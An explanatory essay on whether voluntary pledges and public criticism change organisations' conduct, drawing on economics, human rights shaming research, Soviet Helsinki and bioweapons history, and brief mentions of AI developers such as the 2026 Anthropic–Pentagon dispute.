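# Do voluntary commitments and public criticism change what AI developers do?

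## How a promise or a rebuke could change what an organisation does

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no court or regulator can directly enforce when the promise is made. Governments ask for such commitments where they lack the legal power to give orders, as has often been the case with companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Public criticism, which also requires no legal power, is the open condemnation or exposure of a named organisation by governments, journalists, researchers, campaigners or staff. Political scientists call it naming and shaming when critics publicise an organisation's failings to make it change. Governments and campaigners used both methods on states, chemical makers, banks and clothing brands long before they turned to AI developers.

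A café owner who announces that she will stop serving drinks in plastic cups by summer has made a voluntary commitment. If the local newspaper prints a photograph that spring of plastic cups in her bins and names the café in the headline, that is public criticism. If she then switches to washable mugs, and would not have done so otherwise, that is substantive change, meaning a change in the promised or criticised conduct beyond what would have happened anyway. If she instead hangs up a poster about rainforests and keeps ordering plastic cups, that is image management, meaning statements, policies or gestures that improve how conduct looks without changing it. If she moves the bins indoors and tells her staff not to talk to the reporter, that is concealment, which covers both hiding the conduct and silencing people who could report it.

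The results can be mixed, with mugs at the front counter and plastic cups at the back. The condition about what would have happened anyway is easy to forget. If the town had banned plastic cups from June, the mugs would have been introduced without the promise or the photograph, so neither would have caused the change.

### How words come to cost something

The obvious way for a promise or a rebuke to change what a company does is through its customers. In late February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes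 ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the deal's value at up to $200 million. Users reacted over the weekend. Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on 28 February, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a 775 per cent rise in one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store, while Claude became the most popular iPhone app. These counts cover a few days and don't show how many people cancelled a paid subscription, or how many came back in April.

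Researchers disagree about how much boycotts hurt sales. Soule argued in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021) that protests against firms substantially reduce their sales and profits. One of her examples is the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom, which lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, is more doubtful. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019), he described purchasing data in which people who believed they had joined a boycott bought just as much as people who did not support it. Soule's examples are well-known campaigns and may be exceptions. King thinks boycotts work mostly through the press. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that targets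 conceded more readily when a boycott drew more media coverage.

Bad press matters because investors, potential recruits and employees read it, as well as customers. But investors seem to respond to different tactics than the media do. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015) links boycotts and protests with media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes with investors' sense of risk. Employees can resign, refuse a task or contact a journalist, and companies know this. When Apple spoke out in 2016 against a North Carolina law on which bathrooms transgender people could use, King thought the statement was addressed to Apple's employees as much as to the state's politicians.

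Public criticism can also change how officials treat a firm. King thinks public authorities are less lenient towards firms with damaged reputations, and some evidence suggests that politicians distance themselves too. McDonnell and a co-author found in *Blacklisted Benefactors* that after a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the target's campaign contributions, and the target received fewer invitations to testify in Congress and fewer government contracts. A firm may therefore lose access to officials when it needs it most. Fear of regulation can also influence firms before anyone has drafted a rule, and whole industries have issued pledges to forestall a law.

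These routes all depend on a threatened loss, but an organisation may also change because its officials or managers come to believe in a norm that they first adopted for show. The closest evidence is *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, which followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists repeatedly targeted responded defensively, by setting up a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a social responsibility report, and firms that had done so later became more receptive to activists' demands. Managers may have changed their minds, but the finding fits equally well with the new committee giving a few insiders influence they had lacked. In either case, steps taken to manage a firm's image can lead to substantive change in a later year, and a study that stops early will miss it.

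### Cheap promises and decoupled policies

Economists call talk cheap when it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to show when such talk can still be informative. The Rayco Corporation has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to hire Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding one if it is low. Then she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her, because putting her in the wrong job would hurt her as well as Rayco.

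If the demanding job instead pays better, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say the same thing whether her ability is high or low, so Rayco learns nothing and keeps its initial guess of 50-50. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, the easy job is worth 3 to Rayco if her ability is low and nothing if it is high, for an expected value of 1.5. The demanding job is worth 1 if her ability is high and nothing if it is low, for an expected value of 0.5. So Rayco gives her the easy job whatever she says, even if she is able.

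A safety pledge usually puts the public in the position of the second Rayco. Careful and careless companies both want people to think they are careful, so if signing is no burden and breaking the promise brings no penalty, both will sign. When a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, a vague claim can still carry some meaning. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in an economics dictionary, gives the rule that a more biased expert transmits noisier information. Its suggested remedies include asking additional experts and writing a contract with the speaker. For a pledge, the nearest equivalents are outside inspection and some penalty for breaking it. The theory concerns what a listener can safely infer, not whether the speaker is lying, and Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

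An organisation can sincerely sign a commitment without changing its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of how this happens. Organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because society expects them, and having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Enforcing them often makes the work less efficient, but dropping them would mean losing legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan observed that many organisations therefore keep such policies on paper, let staff work as the job requires, and avoid checking whether the two match. This gap between formal policy and daily practice is called decoupling.

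Unlike concealment, a gap between policy and practice doesn't require anyone to deceive. Meyer and Rowan describe a general habit of good faith: managers delegate to professionals without looking too closely, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes a formality. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, and hospitals try to ignore figures on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also accept credentials at face value, because inspection is troublesome and might uncover problems. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether all this is bad for society, and they thought that staff committed to the façade often work hard behind it to make things come out right. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, later argued that demands for transparency now press organisations to bring policy and practice together. They drew attention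 to a different gap, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a company might run every safety test it promised, and the tests might not detect the danger.

### An invented example in numbers

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to an organisation deciding whether to break a promise, with lost customers, departing staff and annoyed officials in place of a fine.

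An imaginary dye works has promised to clean its waste water before it reaches the river. All the figures here are invented, and the sums of money are in thousands of pounds a year. Keeping the promise costs 40. Being caught breaking it would cost 200, and at first the chance of being caught is 5 per cent. Then campaigners start criticising the firm and watching the river, and the chance rises to 30 per cent. The firm finds that it can bring the chance back down to 5 per cent by discharging the water at night, which costs 5. Later, inspectors install a meter in the outflow pipe, and the chance stays at 25 per cent even if the firm discharges at night. In the final row, a rival undercuts the firm's prices so severely that keeping the promise would cost 300 in lost business, and the firm would certainly be caught breaking it.

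| Situation | Keep the promise | Break it openly | Break it and hide | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No criticism | 40 | 5% of 200 = 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Break it openly |
| Criticism | 40 | 30% of 200 = 60 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Hide |
| Criticism and inspectors | 40 | 60 | 5 + 25% of 200 = 55 | Keep the promise |
| Fierce competition, exposure certain | 300 | 200 | 205 | Break it openly |

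Criticism alone led the firm to hide what it was doing. In general, the firm keeps its promise only if that costs less than breaking it, whether openly or in secret. With these figures, and the campaigners still watching, the chance of catching a firm that hides has to exceed 17.5 per cent. At 17.5 per cent, the expected cost of breaking the promise in secret is 5 plus 17.5 per cent of 200, or 40, which is also the cost of keeping it.

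A harsher penalty is a poor substitute for that meter. If the loss from exposure doubles to 400 and hiding still works, an open breach costs the firm 120 and a secret one costs 25. The firm therefore keeps hiding, which now saves it 95 instead of 45. The loss would have to pass 700 before the firm complied. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) makes this point about law enforcement generally. Punishing a violation discourages it, but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on avoiding detection. Punishing the cover-up as well gives offenders a reason to hide that too. Sanchirico preferred to redesign investigations so that hiding becomes harder, for instance by exploiting the limits of people's memory and the fragility of their agreements to keep quiet.

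Cartels offer a parallel to the invented river example. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) repeat the claim that price-fixing firms have hidden their meetings in more sophisticated ways as enforcement in Europe and the United States has tightened. In their model, a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge more, but only where a leniency programme (lighter treatment for members who confess) is in force.

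The bottom row of the table shows a different problem, which inspectors cannot solve. Even though everyone knows the firm has broken its promise, breaking it is still 100 cheaper than keeping it. Only a larger loss from exposure or a lower cost of keeping the promise would help, and that cost might fall if the rival had to clean its water too.

The sum leaves out conviction. An owner who felt breaking the promise as a loss of 35, even if nobody found out, would have kept it in the first row, because 10 plus 35 is more than 40. Conviction is the only route that works without any chance of detection, and the hardest for an outsider to verify.

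### How researchers measure an effect

A firm that behaves better after criticism might have improved anyway, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the criticism caused the change. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group of similar organisations that did not pledge or that nobody criticised. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) shows how much work this takes. McDonnell and King collected 221 boycotts of American companies announced between 1990 and 2005, and counted the press releases in which each target advertised its good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before and after the announcement. The average rose from 2.42 to 3.37 press releases.

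That rise could have reflected a fashion for such announcements. So for each boycotted firm, McDonnell and King drew three others at random from the 500 largest listed companies, all in the same tier of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking, and kept the one whose earlier count came closest. The 221 matched firms averaged 2.61 releases before the boycotts and about 2.4 afterwards, the second figure being calculated from the published tables. The boycotted firms therefore gained roughly one press release each, while similar firms issued about the same number as before or slightly fewer, and the difference held up in McDonnell and King's statistical tests. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. This is good evidence of image management, but a count of press releases cannot show whether the firms also changed the practice that had angered the boycotters.

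Matching is necessary because the companies that sign pledges or attract criticism are not a random sample. Activists prefer to target large, admired companies, which issue more press releases whether or not they are criticised. The firms quickest to sign a pledge may be those that already do what it requires, so they would have looked better than non-signatories even before they signed. These existing differences can create a false impression of impact, called a selection effect. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see and record, such as a company's assets, and not others, such as how conscientious its chief executive is.

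Chance produces a similar illusion. Suppose a hundred factories are equally dangerous, each averaging ten injuries a year, and only luck moves the count up or down. A newspaper names the five worst, which had sixteen injuries each. The next year those five will probably have about ten each, and the newspaper will appear to have prevented thirty injuries even though no factory became safer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a constant danger in this subject because critics name whoever looks worst. Researchers can account for it by comparing the five with factories elsewhere that had an equally bad year but were not named by a newspaper.

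Disclosure is easier to measure than conduct, because anyone can check whether a policy or report is public. Conduct takes place inside the organisation, which controls access to it and, if Meyer and Rowan are right, may have arranged not to know about it. They write that data on technical performance are often "eliminated or rendered invisible". Researchers therefore tend to measure what organisations publish, and those who graded the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had to do much the same.

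Published figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Closer inspection may raise the number of recorded violations while the true number falls. An organisation may also reduce the abuse that critics watch and increase another that they do not, which is known as substitution. For example, a dye works with a meter in its waste pipe might start burying its sludge. Detecting this requires several measures of conduct over a long period and a comparison group. The older cases from diplomacy and industry come first because they have decades of such records and better comparison groups, which the AI cases mostly lack.

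## Governments criticised for human rights abuses

People who live under a repressive government can rarely make it change through the courts or elections. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how some of them seek help from abroad instead. Local campaigners pass their evidence to foreign allies, who get other governments, international bodies and the press to put pressure on the repressive government. Political scientists call this the boomerang pattern, and the Helsinki monitoring groups of the Soviet bloc used it in the 1970s.

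In 1999 Sikkink, Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp divided what should happen next into five stages. The government starts with repression. When foreign critics take up the case, it moves to denial, disputing the facts or outsiders' right to judge it, and may become more violent. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners, hoping to quieten its critics. Those concessions give local opponents room to organise, and ministers who once dismissed human rights as foreign interference begin to argue about whether they have respected them. The government then formally accepts the norm by signing treaties and changing its laws. Finally, its behaviour becomes consistent with the norm because officials have come to take it for granted.

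Kinzelbach and Lehmann, in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, a 2015 review of the research, stress that this route is possible but not automatic, and that the model does not predict that foreign criticism will succeed without local allies. The model is also hard to test because it predicts that things may get worse before they get better. The original version predicted that resistance would eventually collapse. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, recounts that by 2013 the model had been restated to accept that resistance could persist in wartime, in autocracies, in very strong or very weak states, and in societies where the abuse is deeply embedded. Many of the world's worst abusers fall into these categories.

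### More torture, and perhaps fairer elections

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical test, covering 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. It measured criticism from three sources: press releases and reports by the campaign group Amnesty International, articles mentioning human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. An index from 0 to 3 recorded how many of the three had criticised a country in a given year.

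She measured abuse with two scores. One uses the US State Department's annual reports to measure what she calls political terror: killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The other comes from the American organisation Freedom House and covers political rights, such as fair elections and freedom for opposition parties. She compared criticism in one year with abuse in the next, allowing for each country's earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars, treaties and type of government. The table gives her estimates of how much each score changed with each additional source of criticism. A plus sign means more abuse.

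| Abuse | Scale | Change per additional source | Clearly different from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political terror, overall | 0 to 8 | +0.055 | No |
| Torture | 0 to 2 | +0.047 | Yes |
| Disappearances | 0 to 2 | +0.029 | Yes |
| Abuses of political rights | 0 to 6 | −0.019 | No |

The estimated effects are small. A country that went from no criticism to criticism by all three sources would have moved up the torture scale by about 0.14 the following year. The evidence that political rights improved is weaker than Hafner-Burton's conclusions imply, because the improvement appears only in some of her further tests, such as when she looked three years ahead instead of one.

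Hafner-Burton looked up to ten years ahead and at no point found a clear fall in terror. Five years after the criticism, it was still higher. These longer intervals matter for the five-stage model because a government making tactical concessions might well hold an election while its police went on torturing people, and a study that stopped after a year would miss any later improvement. Neither democracies nor countries that had ratified human rights treaties responded better than others.

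She offered two explanations. Some leaders want to improve but can do so only in part. A president can pass an election law but may have little control over what happens in a distant police station. Other leaders deliberately make the easier reform and use violence to cancel its effect, for example by holding an election and beating people who try to vote.

She takes an example of each from Nigeria. General Sani Abacha seized power in 1993 and jailed and killed his critics. In 1995 he hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the damage oil companies were doing to the Niger Delta. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN all condemned him. Abacha held local elections but terrorised people to keep them away from the polls, and he issued a video and a book blaming Nigeria's bad reputation on foreign propaganda. Olusegun Obasanjo, the civilian president elected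 after Abacha's death, opened inquiries into past abuses and began to restructure the police. He could not disarm the ethnic and local groups that were fighting one another, and almost 1,000 people died within a few months of the transition. It is hard to blame foreign criticism for those deaths, and they fit poorly with a score meant to record what governments do.

### Swapping one abuse for another

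Hafner-Burton's statistics could not show whether governments were unable to stop abuses or had calculated reasons to continue them. They also did not record which abuse the critics had complained about, so they could not show whether governments replaced that abuse with another. For *Repression Substitution* (2019), one of 23 studies in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's research review *Naming and shaming*, Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad recorded which kinds of physical abuse the UN's human rights bodies had condemned in each country. When the UN condemned one kind, that kind tended to decline while others increased. DeMeritt and Conrad were reluctant to conclude that the condemnation caused these changes. The UN also usually condemned several abuses at once, so few cases show what happened after it condemned only one.

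Governments can also choose which rights to improve. In *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights*, Murdie and Peksen (2015) found that governments under pressure from advocacy groups were more inclined to promote rights that did not threaten their power, such as women's social and economic rights. Women still gain from this, so it is more than image management.

Some governments respond more harshly, concealing abuses by punishing those who supply the evidence. When independent UN experts take up a complaint, they send the government a letter, later made public, that names the people and organisations concerned. Algeria's government banned the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights, one of the country's oldest civil society groups, saying it had submitted false information through this procedure. Between 2010 and 2021, countries that received more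 of these letters also tended to repress civil society groups more, and this was true of democracies too.

### Pressure from several sides

*Shaming and Blaming*, a 2012 paper by Murdie and Davis, is more encouraging. It found that criticism by human rights organisations had no effect on its own, but that governments committed fewer physical abuses when it coincided with a strong presence of rights organisations inside the country, or with pressure from other states, international bodies or individuals abroad. Outside pressure mattered more, and it seemed to work even in countries that kept rights organisations out. Murdie and Davis examined criticism by more than 400 organisations, using Reuters news reports coded by who did what to whom. Human Rights Watch's demand for action from the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001, for example, counted as one event. The data covered about 130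 states between 1992 and 2004, according to their summary for OpenGlobalRights, *Shaming and blaming*.

The boomerang theory predicts this, but it is hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's results. Her index already combined criticism from a campaign group, the press and the UN, and terror did not fall even when all three criticised a government. The two studies cover different years and count different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that foreign governments join a campaign more readily when a regime already looks likely to give way, and that local groups are numerous where the government tolerates them. Snyder describes countries with strong civil resistance as the easy cases.

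Criticism may be more effective against mass killing. *J'Accuse!* (Krain, 2012) studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of people for their politics, not their ethnicity or religion) under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that criticism by Amnesty, the Northern media and the UN Commission reduced the severity of the killing. One reason may be that a massacre is harder to hide than a beating in a cell. A later analysis, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found a modest benefit, and only in politicides. It estimated that, in a hypothetical politicide, a single Amnesty report would raise the chance of the killing becoming less severe from 63 to 66.5 per cent. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reviewed the research as a whole and found mixed results on whether shaming helps to prevent atrocities, and little evidence about what makes it work.

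### Who is doing the criticising

A government may care more about who accuses it than about the accusation. Every UN member goes through the Universal Periodic Review, in which other members comment on its human rights record and recommend changes. It then states which recommendations it accepts. In a 2018 study of these reviews, Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments criticise selectively and that those under review accept recommendations from friendly states more often. The states most likely to persuade a government are therefore often the least inclined to criticise it.

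A government that accepts a recommendation is making a voluntary commitment in a diplomatic meeting, which it may not carry out. It can accept a request to "continue its efforts" without doing anything new, or accept a recommendation to pass a law it was already about to pass. High acceptance rates for friendly critics therefore show that governments answer their friends more politely. Finding out whether criticism from friends also reduces torture would require a record of what happened in the prisons.

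Governments also have reasons to criticise that have little to do with the victims. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate, 2025) reports two survey experiments in the United States. In one, respondents read about an imaginary country that abused human rights, and only some of them learned that the American government had criticised it. Those respondents thought better of their own government, considered it more committed to human rights, and were slightly more willing to accept violations at home. In the other, the government gained approval even when it criticised an ally. Governments can therefore gain approval at home from criticism that achieves nothing abroad. This helps to explain why they keep issuing it, and the countries they criticise may well suspect this motive.

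According to Public Seminar, fear of retribution has kept many Muslim nations silent about China's abuse of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

### Anger in the criticised country

Snyder thinks the problem lies in shaming itself, not only in who does it. He uses the word narrowly, for emotional public criticism that attacks the target's identity as well as its actions. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a bad act, from shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. People can make up for a bad act but may be unable to fix a flaw in themselves, so shame is more likely to lead to anger or denial. People also get much of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. When foreigners denounce a practice that many citizens accept, even citizens who had no part in the abuse may feel attacked, and their leaders can present resistance as loyalty to the nation.

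His strongest example comes from Kenya, where British churches tried in the 1920s and 1930s to stop their parishioners from cutting girls' genitals. The clergy in one region, Kabare, discussed the practice with people, while those in another shamed parishioners who kept it up and expelled them from the church. Jomo Kenyatta, who later led the country to independence, took up the issue as proof of British cultural imperialism. By the end of the century, the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 per cent in Kabare but remained at around 60 per cent in the other region. However, the two regions may have differed in other ways, and the clergy's approach may not explain a difference measured some seventy years later.

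Survey experiments test the psychology more strictly. Researchers such as Brian Greenhill and Dan Reiter (2022) have used them to study how criticism affects individuals' attitudes. The researchers choose at random who sees the criticism, so any difference in answers between those who saw it and those who didn't is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each group. Bassan-Nygate cites work by Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2019) in which criticism by foreign governments made the public in the target country less favourable to human rights, as Snyder would expect.

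However, criticism also informs people. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012), in *Makers and Shapers*, argued that citizens of repressive states may not realise that abuses are getting worse unless human rights organisations tell them. The same report might anger one reader and inform another. Surveys also cannot establish how governments respond, since a regime may free a prisoner even while its public is angry at the foreigners who asked for the release.

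Snyder thinks campaigners should continue, but he expects criticism to work better when it comes from insiders or respected outsiders, targets an act that people can change, and lets the offender regain good standing. Chinese nationalists, for instance, campaigned effectively against binding girls' feet by arguing that it made China look backward to the rest of the world. He also recommends offering reforms as technical help. Some Indian police officers told a researcher that they had to torture suspects because the local courts did not work, a problem that denunciation would not fix.

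### The case for speaking up

Defenders of shaming reply that it can prevent abuses before they begin. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* accepts that governments rarely stop an abuse once it has begun, and finds, like others, that actual criticism has no effect on it, because a government that tortures has usually allowed for the criticism in advance. It argues that shaming helps earlier, when a government that expects exposure decides not to start. In 1994 the Mexican army had surrounded the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group demanding political rights for indigenous people, and many observers expected a massacre. Journalists and campaigners around the world were watching, and the government negotiated instead.

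The author measured the threat of exposure by the amount of human rights monitoring in each country from 1976 to 2017. The author estimates that monitoring cut the risk of new abuses by 30 per cent in many countries. Torture was about 60 per cent lower at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones. This fits the case of the dye works in the previous section, which kept its promise only once inspectors had made it difficult to hide a breach. But monitoring isn't random either, because monitors work most easily where rulers let them in, and those rulers may be less inclined to torture in the first place.

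Some people at risk of abuse have asked for public criticism. The Azerbaijani journalist Khadija Ismayilova, who had investigated corruption in the president's family, expected to be arrested and left a letter for foreign diplomats and reporters. She wrote "Thank you, but no" to those who could offer only private diplomacy. She wanted people abroad to speak publicly so that the people of Azerbaijan would know they had support. Kinzelbach and Lehmann, who tell her story, think that keeping human rights on the international agenda can be reason enough to speak publicly, even when nobody can predict the result.

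### How far selection effects limit the evidence

In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror in Hafner-Burton's data. Only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the ten countries Amnesty criticised most. The ten also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Amnesty reports more on powerful countries and those with Western backing, and the press and the UN have their own biases.

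How critics choose their targets and timing can distort the results in either direction. If they criticise governments that are already getting worse, abuse will rise afterwards even where the criticism helped. If they criticise when abuse is at a peak, it will probably fall anyway through regression to the mean. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by using factors that predict criticism but should not affect repression directly, such as the size of a country's armed forces. But the size of the armed forces probably does affect repression, and she warned that the method was weak for political terror.

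The same doubt applies to the substitution finding, because UN members may tend to condemn whichever abuse is at its height while others are at a low point. Cases like Abacha's, where the election and the violence against voters happened at the same time, make deliberate substitution more believable than the correlations alone do. If the defenders are right about deterrence, the comparison group is also suspect, because some uncriticised governments behaved well for fear of criticism.

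The studies still give good reason to doubt that criticism by itself regularly stops torture, since researchers on both sides of the argument failed to find such an effect. They give much weaker evidence that criticism causes torture, because the increases are small and the same figures would appear if a government was already becoming more abusive.

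## Two Soviet promises: human rights at Helsinki and the ban on biological weapons

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of a promise or a rebuke from worldwide statistics. The Soviet Union allows a narrower comparison, because the same leaders made two promises in the 1970s and broke both. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1972 and which came into force in 1975, legally bound them not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 included a promise to respect human rights, but it was not legally binding. News of the human rights abuses often reached the West within days, while outsiders took more than a decade to establish that the Soviet Union had broken the weapons ban.

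### What Moscow wanted from Helsinki

Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe, adopted the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe after two years of talks. The negotiators sorted the agenda into "baskets", according to a briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library: security, economic and scientific cooperation, contact between people across borders, and follow-up arrangements.

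At Helsinki, Moscow cared most about security. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, part of a history textbook, Eastern leaders were pleased that the West had at last officially accepted Europe's postwar frontiers, and they agreed to a long list of rights. However, the accords still allowed states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement.

The human rights promise is the seventh of the Final Act's ten principles. It covers freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". All ten principles apply equally, although most observers assumed that Moscow would use the sixth, which forbids states to intervene in one another's internal affairs, to dismiss any complaint made under the seventh. The Act also required every government to publish the text, so Soviet citizens could read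 what their leaders had signed, and scheduled the first meeting to review progress for 1977.

### Citizens who monitored the promise

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other Moscow dissidents founded a group to "assist" the government in carrying out the agreement. The Moscow Helsinki Group, as it became known, collected evidence of abuses and passed it to foreign diplomats and journalists. Its members could say that they were only asking the state to do what it had promised. Others followed their example and founded groups in Ukraine and Lithuania that November, according to the notes to *Stopping Helsinki Groups* (2018), a translated report by Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security police.

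In Czechoslovakia, the playwright Václav Havel and some 240 others signed a declaration called Charter 77 in January 1977. It listed rights the state had accepted and described how officials denied them, for instance by keeping people out of their professions because of their opinions. The authorities sacked many of the signatories, and later jailed Havel for nearly four years. The Charter cited Helsinki, but also two United Nations human rights covenants that had become binding on Czechoslovakia in 1976, so the signatories were relying on law as well as a pledge.

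The review meetings gave such groups a deadline and an audience. Diplomats met in Belgrade in 1977–78, Madrid in 1980–83 and Vienna in 1986–89, and Western delegations used these meetings to raise the cases of prisoners. Before the Belgrade meeting began, Andropov complained in his report of 5 January 1977 that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat to have the group's information used there. He added that the KGB was working to "compromise" the members and end their activities.

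The arrests began the next month. Soviet leaders had already considered what foreigners would think. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) describes a memo that Andropov wrote before the group existed. He counted 860 political prisoners, and another 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment", usually a warning from the KGB, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite the attention from abroad. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, thought the memo was meant to justify the KGB's policy to the Central Committee. If he was right, foreign attention had forced the KGB to defend repression within the party but had not forced it to stop.

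Foreign opinion seems to have influenced when the trials took place. The Bukovsky Archive, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a KGB memo on how the American embassy and foreign reporters reacted when the police arrested the Helsinki monitor Anatoly Shcharansky in March 1977. In another, from April 1978, officials discussed postponing the trials of Shcharansky, Orlov and two other monitors until a politically suitable time. Courts had convicted all four by the end of July.

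By 1980 the Helsinki pledge looked like a failure. Blake's *Killing the Spirit of Helsinki*, a *Time* article published five years after the signing, reported that arrests of dissidents had soared and that Jewish emigration had fallen from an average of 4,275 people a month in 1979 to 1,625. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked relations with Washington in between, and probably had more to do with the fall in emigration than Helsinki did. By 1981 every member of the Ukrainian group was in prison, and the Moscow group disbanded the following year. The government was also concealing its abuses by jailing the people who reported them.

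### Whether Helsinki helped to end communist rule

Thomas (2001) argued in *The Helsinki Effect* that the pledge mattered a great deal over a longer period. In his account, it made human rights a regular subject of East–West diplomacy and gave scattered opponents a common platform, which weakened one-party rule and contributed to the largely peaceful revolutions of 1989. In the five-stage model of human rights change, too, repression can worsen before it eases.

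Other explanations don't depend on a pledge. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 cut its export earnings. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, loosened censorship and released political prisoners. Above all, he did not send in the army when communist governments in Eastern Europe lost control in 1989. His predecessors had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and a similar response would probably have defeated the movements of 1989, however well their members knew the Final Act.

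Thomas doesn't dismiss these other causes, but he thinks the Helsinki norms also help to explain Gorbachev's reforms. This is plausible because Western governments had been asking about prisoners for a decade, so a Soviet leader who wanted better relations knew he would have to release some. But Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want better relations, and we can't know what would have happened in the 1980s without the Final Act.

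Communist states that did not sign provide a crude comparison group. Eight communist states signed in 1975, and one-party rule had ended in all of them by the end of 1991. Albania, the only European state that refused to take part, abandoned one-party rule at about the same time. China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam did not sign either, and their communist parties are still in power. This pattern fits Gorbachev's decision at least as well as it fits Thomas's argument for the pledge, because most of the signatories depended on Soviet troops to keep their governments in place, and the Asian states and Cuba did not.

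The monitoring wasn't entirely new either. Soviet dissidents had founded a group to document abuses in 1969, six years before Helsinki, and an underground journal, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, was already publishing such reports. Some of this work would have continued without Helsinki. Helsinki gave the dissidents a text that their own government had signed and a series of meetings at which foreigners could hold it to its word. There is good evidence that this helped them organise and be heard, but how much it contributed to the fall of communism is much less certain.

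### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was legally binding, unlike the Final Act, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also permitted research for defence and medicine, so whether a laboratory was legal could depend on what its managers intended.

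President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly maintained and expanded its own for decades (Medical Xpress, 2016). The treaty therefore committed the United States to giving up weapons it had already abandoned. Anyone who compared the two countries after 1975 and credited the treaty with American restraint would be mistaking a selection effect for an effect of the treaty.

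In April 1974, two years after signing the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Its network of institutes and factories eventually employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people, many of them in secret weapons work. Thousands of insiders must have had some idea that the state was breaking its promise. But anyone who told a foreigner risked prosecution for treason, and there was no equivalent of the Moscow Helsinki Group to which they could report violations of the weapons ban instead.

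### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people east of the Ural Mountains. News reached the Western press early in 1980, beginning with a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. Soviet journals published a different explanation, that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

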